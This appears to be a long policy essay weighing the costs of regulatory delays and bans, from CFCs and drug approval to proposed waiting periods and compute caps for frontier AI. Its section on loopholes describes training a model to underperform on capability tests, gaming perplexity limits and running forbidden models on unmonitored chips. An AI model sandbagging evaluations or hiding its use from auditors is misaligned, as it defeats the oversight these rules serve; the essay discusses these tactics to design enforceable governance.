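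Some trade continued illegally despite the ban. By 2005, estimates put it at 10 to 20 percent of legal trade, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). Governments had agreed in 1997 to require import and export licences for the chemicals, partly so that customs officers could tell legal shipments from smuggled ones. Enforcing the ban therefore came to depend on licensing.

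The CFC ban was also easier to enforce because anyone with the right instruments could check the air for violations. After 2012, emissions of one CFC rose although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

### Passing, enforcing and lifting the rules

Supporters of procedural delay expect a review to be easier to adopt than a ban. In New York, for example, Governor Paterson vetoed a bill to suspend fracking permits in December 2010 but ordered the state's review of fracking to continue. The review also gave opponents four more years to organise, and by 2014 a ban was politically possible.

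A ban can be easier to pass than a licensing system. The American ban on mitochondrial replacement needed only a few lines in a budget law that Congress had to pass anyway, whereas Britain licensed the technique only after years of public consultation and a full parliamentary vote. Gas companies and landowners stood to gain from fracking and could lobby against a ban, but the families who stood to gain from mitochondrial replacement, those who carry mitochondrial disease, are few and scattered.

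A ban usually gives companies more certainty than a delay does. The Montreal Protocol's fixed dates gave chemical companies a reason to invest in substitutes, because they knew when customers would need them. New York's drillers had no date to plan around during the state's delay. But a clear rule can be easy to get around. New York's ban covered fracking with water, so in 2023 a company began asking landowners for leases to frack with carbon dioxide instead. The state had to pass another law in 2024 to stop it.

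Procedures have an advantage over a ban when the activity is hard to see. A drilling rig is visible from the road, so New York could enforce its ban cheaply. Work on human eggs takes place out of sight in laboratories, and the public learned of Zhang's work only after the child was born. The Newcastle clinic reports to its regulator because it would lose its licence if it didn't. A licence gives developers this reason to cooperate only if they have a realistic chance of getting one.

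The American rider has been hard to reverse, even though it lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its draft budget, but the full committee put it back within weeks. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the House's budget bill for 2027 repeats it, even though the British results had been public for almost a year. The ban also prevents American trials that might produce evidence for lifting it. New York's ban has become harder to undo because the legislature wrote it into law in 2020.

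Procedures give an industry more opportunities than a ban does to influence its regulator. During New York's review of fracking, state officials showed drilling companies a draft of the rules weeks before the public saw it, according to emails that an environmental group published in 2012. Companies can also influence bans. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits on them when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Its support helped the resulting treaty, so an industry's interest in a rule does not always make the rule worse.

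### When a review amounts to a ban

A review without an end can work as a ban, as it did for US wind projects, without anyone having to defend a refusal. Norse Energy, a company with gas leases in New York, filed for bankruptcy in 2012 while it waited for the state to finish its review of fracking. Its trustee sued to make the state finish, but a judge dismissed the case in July 2014 because the trustee had no legal standing. Governor Cuomo won re-election that November without saying whether he would allow fracking, and announced a ban six weeks later. Voters had no decision to blame him for until then, and the state published its reasons the following year.

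This criticism also applies to some bans. Because the American rider is part of a much larger budget law, members of Congress can vote for it without taking a public position on mitochondrial disease. Applicants have no refusal to appeal because, legally, the FDA never received their application. Accountability therefore depends more on whether officials have to make a decision and give reasons for it than on whether the law calls the rule a review or a ban.

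To tell a delay from a ban in practice, one can check whether anyone has passed the procedure. The HFEA approved all 32 of the applications it had decided, while New York approved no large-scale fracking wells. One can also check whether the reviewer can justify the time taken, as the WTO panel required of the EU in the dispute over GM crops. If a technology is new or very dangerous, the reviewer may have good reason to approve nothing for years, because it can take that long for anyone to develop a safe design.

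Lawmakers could require a reviewer to approve or refuse by a fixed date and to publish the reasons. Such a rule would have helped Norse Energy's investors, who could have challenged a refusal or moved their money. It might not have led to more drilling, because a regulator that must decide before it has enough evidence may refuse. New York's health department still considered the evidence inadequate after six years.

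## What does delay cost?

Medicine has some of the best records of the harm caused by delay, because regulators note when an application arrives and when they approve it. Researchers can also study the effects of both slower and faster approval in the United States, where Congress slowed drug approval in 1962 and sped it up in 1992.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Before 1962 an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. It could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better data, and each request restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to malformed limbs in babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but very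 few in the United States, because Kelsey had held it up for a little over a year.

Congress responded with a stricter law. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and get the FDA's approval before selling it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

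Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring magazine profile of Peltzman, reports his other findings that the law and the FDA's way of enforcing it had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of new drugs that didn't work, and that drugs kept off the market would have prevented sickness and death worth a net $300 million to $400 million a year.

Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the law by projecting the pattern of the 1950s forward. But thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing, and chemists may already have found the easiest drugs. Britain is a better comparison because it tightened its rules less. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway,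 the American rules halved the productivity of research, and a simple before-and-after comparison greatly overstates their effect by attributing the whole sixfold fall to them.

### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that patients' earlier access to drugs was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. (A life-year is one extra year of life for one person.)

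Philipson and colleagues compared this with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe, which they put at no more than 56,000 life-years. This upper limit is deliberately high, because they blamed every withdrawal on the faster reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. But it leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

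The life-years gained are economic gains to patients and companies, converted at what appears to be $100,000 per life-year, rather than results from following patients. In dollars, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the harm from reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Faster review therefore probably did more good than harm, but the highest estimate of harm is close to the lowest estimate of the gain.

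A month's delay does much more harm for some products than for others. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the quick approval of covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because the vaccines helped the whole economy as well as the people who received them. Delay also does harm by leading many patients to turn to treatments that the FDA does not control, some of them useless or unsafe.

### Golden Rice

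Golden Rice is genetically modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in countries where people eat little besides rice. Scientists in Switzerland and Germany announced the crop in 2000, but India has never approved it.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. To work out what could justify the delay, they treated approval as a decision that is hard to reverse. A government then has reason to wait for more information, and should approve only once the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by a margin. Given the size of the health benefits, the delay made sense only if the government thought Golden Rice would cost India at least $199 million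 a year in other ways.

People often misreport both numbers. The $199 million is the lowest figure someone would have to believe for the delay to be rational, not a loss that anyone measured. The headline of Genetic Literacy Project's *Cambridge study golden rice opposition has cost almost 2b* (2014) misreported 1.4 million life-years as 1.4 million lives. A child who dies at five loses perhaps 60 years, so even if the whole loss came from such deaths, there would be about 23,000 of them.

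The estimate also assumes that Golden Rice was available from early 2000. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In Philippine field trials the chosen line yielded less than ordinary rice, so they started again with another. Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone conclude that difficult plant breeding, not opposition, delayed the crop. If they are right, procedure caused only a small part of the loss. But strict rules on outdoor trials also meant that breeders discovered such problems later, so the two causes are hard to separate. In their 2016 reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman still blamed "misguided regulations" for the loss of millions of healthy life-years.

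The harm from delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime. Greenpeace calls Golden Rice "neither needed nor necessary" because governments can hand out vitamin pills or add vitamin A to other foods. Lomborg (2013) replies in *A Golden Rice Opportunity* that in India pills cost $4,300 for each life saved and fortified food about $2,700, and that Golden Rice would be much cheaper. Both points can be true. A child who already gets the pills loses little from the delay, but the pills don't reach every child.

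The Philippines was the first country to approve commercial planting of Golden Rice, in July 2021, and farmers harvested their first crop in 2022. After farmers' groups and Greenpeace sued, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 and stopped cultivation until the government could prove that the rice was safe and had met every legal requirement. Farmers were already growing the rice by then, so plant breeding did not cause this delay.

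### Coal in place of reactors

Procedure probably added one to four years to a typical US reactor project begun in the mid-1970s, and that delay led to deaths as well as costing money. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a common estimate for Europe is that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. If coal replaced all of the missing electricity, each year of delay to one reactor would have caused about 200 deaths, and four years about 800.

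The number of reactors never built matters more than the delay to each one. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate that the slowdown in reactor building after the 1986 Chernobyl accident has led to the loss of 318 million life-years worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. They used satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how much cleaner the air is where there are nuclear plants, then applied a standard conversion from air pollution to length of life.

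These numbers are almost certainly too high. If each death from pollution takes ten years of life, 318 million life-years means about 32 million deaths. In 2013 the NASA scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that all the nuclear power generated since 1971 had prevented about 1.8 million deaths. It is hard to believe that the missing reactors would have saved 17 times as many people as the real ones did. Makarin and colleagues also warn that the estimate "should not be interpreted literally".

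The estimate covers everything that followed from Chernobyl, including public fear, so it does not isolate the cost of licensing either. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the study, does find that longer construction delays in democracies drove the decline. The researchers could not estimate how many accidents a smaller industry avoided. However, they found that utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because new ones were not replacing them, and that older reactors had more accidents, so delaying a safer technology can prolong the use of a more dangerous one.

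### Who pays and who gains

The people who lose most from delay often can't object. A patient who dies while a drug that would have saved them is still under review may never learn that the drug exists.

Delay also hurts small companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that after the United States tightened its drug rules, innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. A large company can spread the cost of approval over many products and survive a refusal that might ruin a company with only one. Companies whose drugs are already on sale gain from reduced competition, which Peltzman estimated cost American patients $50 million a year in higher prices.

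Those who gain from a delay may try to prolong it. After Chernobyl, US fossil-fuel companies gave more money to members of Congress, and Makarin and colleagues found that these donations became linked to votes against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising printed more articles against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. They were no more likely than other members to raise other public safety issues, which suggests that safety was not their main concern.

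### When is a delay worth its cost?

A delay is worth having if it prevents more expected harm than it causes:

Fall in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > benefit forgone

Suppose a year's delay to advanced AI costs 3 percent of one year's world output, and a disaster would cost 50 years of output. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 0.03 ÷ 50, or 0.06 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would be enough. If the disaster would cost only five years of output, the risk would have to fall by more than 0.6 percentage points.

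Delay can make a disaster more likely if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. Suppose a careful developer would run a 5 percent risk of disaster today and a 4 percent risk after a year's delay, while its rival would run a 10 percent risk. If there is a 10 percent chance that the delay hands the rival the lead, the overall risk after the delay is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 percent, so waiting still reduces the risk. If that chance is 20 percent, the overall risk is 5.2 percent, so the delay costs money and also makes a disaster more likely. With these numbers, delay increases the risk once the chance of losing the lead exceeds about 17 percent.

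Deaths during the delay can also raise the threshold. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would have saved all of them and a disaster would kill everybody, a year's delay has to reduce the risk of disaster by at least 0.75 percentage points, more than twelve times as much as in the first example. If AI would have prevented only one in ten of those deaths, the threshold is 0.075 points.

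Nobody can measure the risk from AI to within a tenth of a percentage point, but on most of these assumptions the threshold is so low that the exact loss from delay hardly matters. It matters more whether the delay reduces the risk at all, which depends on what people do with the time and on who else is building AI.

### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries cannot switch back.

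In their example, society initially sees a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up. Each year without a disaster lowers the perceived chance, which by their equation falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. If the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, full adoption takes about 40 years.

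When the technology raises growth by 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the potential harm grows faster too. Starting a few years later also loses only a small part of the total value when a technology will be enormously valuable for a very long time. The result holds only if the possible damage is large compared with what the technology produces. Otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

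In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this, as can a rule that keeps the technology out of the most sensitive industries until a set date. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies liable for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them beforehand. That is a good argument for using liability to handle ordinary harms, but not a disaster that kills everyone, because no court would be left to collect damages.

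Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. If people discover dangers mainly by using it, they learn little from a long wait and would do better to try it early in a few places. The model also covers adoption, not invention, and includes no rival country. It supports slow deployment much more clearly than a pause in research.

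### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year and, judging by what people pay to avoid danger, values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. That is more than six, so people should use AI for a while. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is five, and they should shut it down immediately.

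How long they should run the AI depends on how much satisfaction people gain as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should run it for 40 years, accept a one-in-three chance of extinction and end up 55 times as rich. If satisfaction approaches a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

Jones then considers a one-time gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or delivers its benefits permanently. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

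| What AI delivers | Each doubling of income adds about the same | Satisfaction levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 5% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |
| Unlimited wealth | 93% | 7% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% |

In the right-hand column, which Jones finds more plausible, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of disaster. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of dying in a disaster. The case for hurrying AI therefore depends much more on its medical benefits than on the wealth it could create.

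Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though he notes that many would disagree. His model also treats the decision as a single gamble with no option to wait, but he accepts that delay may be best while safety research can still reduce the risk. Tom Houlden added a pause to the model in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and after his code was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that some pauses are worthwhile.

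### How long to wait for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If medical advances from superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years of life, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

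This comparison looks only at the average. It would also favour a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. It offers no choice between launching now and launching later, either, so Bostrom adds one. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed share each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

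where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
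|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the danger is soon gone. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people die during the wait. It converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent (1 in 40) chance of death each year. The real figure is about 0.75 percent, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. Using that rate, the recommended wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year rises from eight months to about eleven years. Accounting for people growing older would shorten this a little.

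The results also depend on other assumptions. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, it becomes best to wait 29 years. Counting future generations would change the answer even more, because extinction would also prevent their lives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that when future generations are counted, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, replies to the new paper in *Full speed ahead* and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

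Bostrom does not think his models settle what governments should do, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, and a pause that exempts national security could push the work into the military. Based on the models, he advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Safety researchers would learn most in the first months after a superintelligent system existed, because they could test the system itself.

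Like Alexander, he prefers that the leading developer save its lead for this final pause. But for a system with an initial risk of 50 percent, the pause needed in his scenarios ranges from four months to four years, and is most often about 16 months. He says today's leader is only a few months ahead, so in most of these scenarios a developer acting alone would lose its lead before the pause ended.

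## How much time would review or waiting periods buy in frontier AI?

In Bostrom's model, the best pause is often about 16 months. By early December 2026, no government or company had adopted a wait anywhere near that long for frontier AI. The longest was Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to a single training run. How much such a wait delays frontier AI depends on what it blocks and how much research the developer can still do during it.

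### What each procedure blocks

In an order on AI and cybersecurity signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). China Military Online reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry pressed for 14. Agencies had 60 days to write the classified tests of hacking ability that determine which models the order covers.

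Companies take part in the review voluntarily, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). OpenAI said the same week that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The administration has since settled the details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A company that hands over its model while still preparing the launch may lose no time, because the review can finish before the company is ready to launch.

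Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply inside the company. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own version, which it calls an experiment, lasts 14 days and starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

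Others have proposed stricter rules. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Larsen and Dean would cap the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, for example at 15 percent. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would not train models with perplexity below the limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

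| Procedure | What it blocks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government review of up to 30 days | Release of a model | In operation, voluntary |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Proposed for legislation |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic's experiment |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The start of one training run | Under way at Anthropic |
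| Nine-month rule | Use of newer models in AI research | Proposed |
| 15 percent cap on computing power | Most research into stronger models | Proposed |
| Perplexity limit | Pretraining of models that predict text better | Proposed |

### Why holding back a release need not slow research

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September it shelved the model because it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Customers never got that model, but by mid-November, only weeks after its planned launch, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

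OpenAI's decision applied only to the release. A company that shelves a model can still study what went wrong, reuse the methods that worked and start on the next version. Unless a rule forbids it, the company can also use the shelved model in its own research. A government review before release has the same limitation.

Holding back a model may even speed up research. Before a launch, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its partners and train the model for tasks that only customers need. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that this work slows the development of the next model. He expects the leading companies to keep their best models to themselves as AI research accelerates. But a company that releases nothing would eventually lose revenue and might then have less money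 for chips.

Patel would therefore add a condition to Amodei's waiting period. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Outsiders would have time to discover the model's faults, and governments would see what the company had built. The company could train the released model to refuse advanced AI research, to stop foreign rivals using it to speed up their own work.

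One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is also too dangerous to build its own successor. This is convincing if the danger is that the model acts against its developer's wishes, but less so if the danger is misuse. A company's own researchers are unlikely to ask a model for help with a biological weapon, but one of its millions of users might. A model could therefore be safe enough to use in the laboratory and still need months of work on its safeguards before release.

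### How a wait becomes a delay

The AI Futures Project's model treats AI progress as a loop.

1. Human researchers and AI models design experiments and run them on the company's chips.
2. Successful experiments produce better algorithms. Together with a growing supply of chips, these produce more capable AI models.
3. The new models write more of the code and choose better experiments.
4. Research speeds up, and the next models arrive sooner.

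An internal waiting period interrupts the third step. The new model exists, but researchers have to continue with the previous one.

A simplified example shows how much a waiting period could delay progress. Suppose each generation of models takes 12 months of work at today's speed, and each new generation doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the first generation takes 12 months, the second six and the third three. If the company must wait two months before using each new model for research, researchers spend the first two months after the first generation arrives working at the old speed. They complete two months' worth of the 12 months of work needed for the second generation, then do the remaining ten months' worth at double speed, which takes five months. The second generation therefore takes seven months instead of six.

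| Generation | Months without a wait | Months with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |
| Third | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 22.5 | 25.5 |

Each two-month wait costs one month, because the old model does half as much work as the new one would have done. As long as the wait ends before the next generation is ready, the loss is:

Time lost = length of the wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

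The delays add up because every generation starts late and then has its own wait. But if a new model makes research only 10 percent faster, a 60-day wait delays research by five or six days. By this formula, if each new model doubled the speed of research, Häggström's six 14-day waits would delay it by 42 days, not 84.

### What the model predicts

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's results for waits that continue throughout rapid progress. For the longer wait, the project assumed that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI system. This assumption is generous, since Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable systems. Gould and Bostock used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

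| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The figures for the first two milestones are medians. The delay grows with each milestone because more generations of models have had to wait. A 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by about 120 days, which is only a third of a year. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

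### Why one late training run hardly matters

The same model predicts that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a 14-day wait for every AI model would delay those capabilities more.

The delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments and apply the results once pretraining starts in January. They can also improve existing models through post-training, which teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, delaying the next pretraining run would not delay that milestone.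 The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model.

Amodei nonetheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long may set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment, which the prediction may also miss. Depending on how many move and for how long, this could slow research more than the late training run does.

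### A cap on computing power buys more time

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI research by AI becomes extremely fast, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. The cap has a larger effect than a waiting period because researchers can run fewer experiments from the first day onward, whichever model they use.

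In their example, an AI company without a cap spends 66 percent of its computing power on making models more capable. An equation quoted by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives an idea of what a cut to 15 percent would do:

Speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

The cap would leave researchers with 23 percent of their former computing power. With the same amount of labour, software would improve about half as fast, since 0.23 to the power of 0.45 is about 0.5. The real slowdown should be greater, because the AI agents that supply some of the labour run on the same chips.

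Tadepalli's argument also favours a cap. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. After allowing for those chips, he puts AI's share below half. If he is right, rules that limit only the use of AI in research would not address the larger cause.

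Waiting periods have the advantage of slowing development more as models grow more capable, because each new model speeds up research more than the last. They have little effect at first, whereas a compute cap gains most of its time early, while models are still relatively weak. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and a colleague (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two, so that development slows at once and then slows further as models become more dangerous.

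### How uncertain are the estimates?

Gould and Bostock's results agree well with Lifland's, but both come from the same model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. The AI Futures Project describes its estimates as medians of wide distributions.

In a variant by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, the forecast depends heavily on how fast AI gets better at judging whether an improvement on a test will be useful in the real world. Good researchers need this skill, but it is hard to teach an AI because nobody can score it quickly. If AI improves at it as fast as at other research skills, the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work is June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July. If AI improves at it one sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

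That 20-month difference is four times the project's longest estimate of the delay from a 90-day wait. The same assumption also affects how much delay the wait causes. If each new model speeds up research only a little, researchers lose little by using the old one.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule works in the same way, which the group considers an advantage. The rule does little harm if progress turns out to be slow, and it restrains progress most if it is explosive. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself could therefore accept the rule as a precaution with little downside. A compute cap would not reassure them in this way, because it takes chips away from researchers however fast progress is.

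### What builds up during a wait

Each of these procedures creates an overhang. Under a compute cap, a company still owns the chips and can return them to research when the cap ends. Under a perplexity limit, researchers keep discovering better algorithms that no one is yet allowed to use in a large training run. Spies could steal those discoveries, or the company could use them all at once if the limit were lifted. During a waiting period, the overhang is the finished model.

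Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a rule harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the earlier delay prevented. A government can reduce this risk by lifting a limit gradually. A rolling 60-day wait also limits the overhang, because models leave the queue as new ones enter it. If the government abolished the wait, researchers would immediately gain access to at most 60 days' worth of new models, while ending a long compute cap could release far more.

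Employees at AI companies have considered how to design a waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one that would let a company keep training a model during the wait. Blocking training would cause algorithmic improvements to accumulate, and would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, since each one would delay the next.

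### How a company could get around the rules

A company could evade a rule that covers only "significantly" better models by splitting one large improvement into ten small ones. Annawang's proposal would prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would add up until they triggered a new wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would begin when the company gave an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so the company could not quietly substitute a better version later. In an emergency, the auditor could release one model early, for example to fight an AI that was already causing damage.

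Companies could also train a model to do badly on the tests that decide whether a rule applies. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appear. Companies could manipulate perplexity in stranger ways. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot this, but subtler versions probably exist.

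The exception for safety work is another loophole. Anthropic's 14-day rule forbids research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models, but much alignment research also makes models more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, so it would make companies publish the results of work they count as safety research. A company could still disguise capabilities research as safety research, but its competitors would get the results too.

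Enforcing even a simple waiting period requires auditors to know how a company is using its chips. Otherwise the company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored machines, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Under Larsen and Dean's proposed system, companies would record the user, chip type and hours for every job. They might publish a breakdown every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not counted as capabilities research.

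Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version would fail against a company under strong pressure to cheat, and estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. An AI developer might also move some of the work outside the company, for example by paying another firm to generate training data, so the rules would have to cover purchases of such data too.

### Could a court stop it?

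The June order faces little legal risk because it compels nobody, but a mandatory system would face much more. The AI Futures Project notes that giving an agency the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so stretching an old statute to cover AI models would be risky.

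Companies could also argue that requiring a licence to release a model restricts free speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could require approval before a cinema showed a film only if the censor decided quickly and a court could promptly review the decision. In 1999 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to encryption, ruling that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing his source code. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its export rules before the court could decide.

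Courts have not settled whether an AI model's weights count as speech. Weights are long lists of numbers that nobody reads, but so is much of the software that courts have considered. If judges did apply *Freedman*, an open-ended review before release would be especially vulnerable. A rule about which models a company may use in its own research would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, because it would not stop anyone from publishing.

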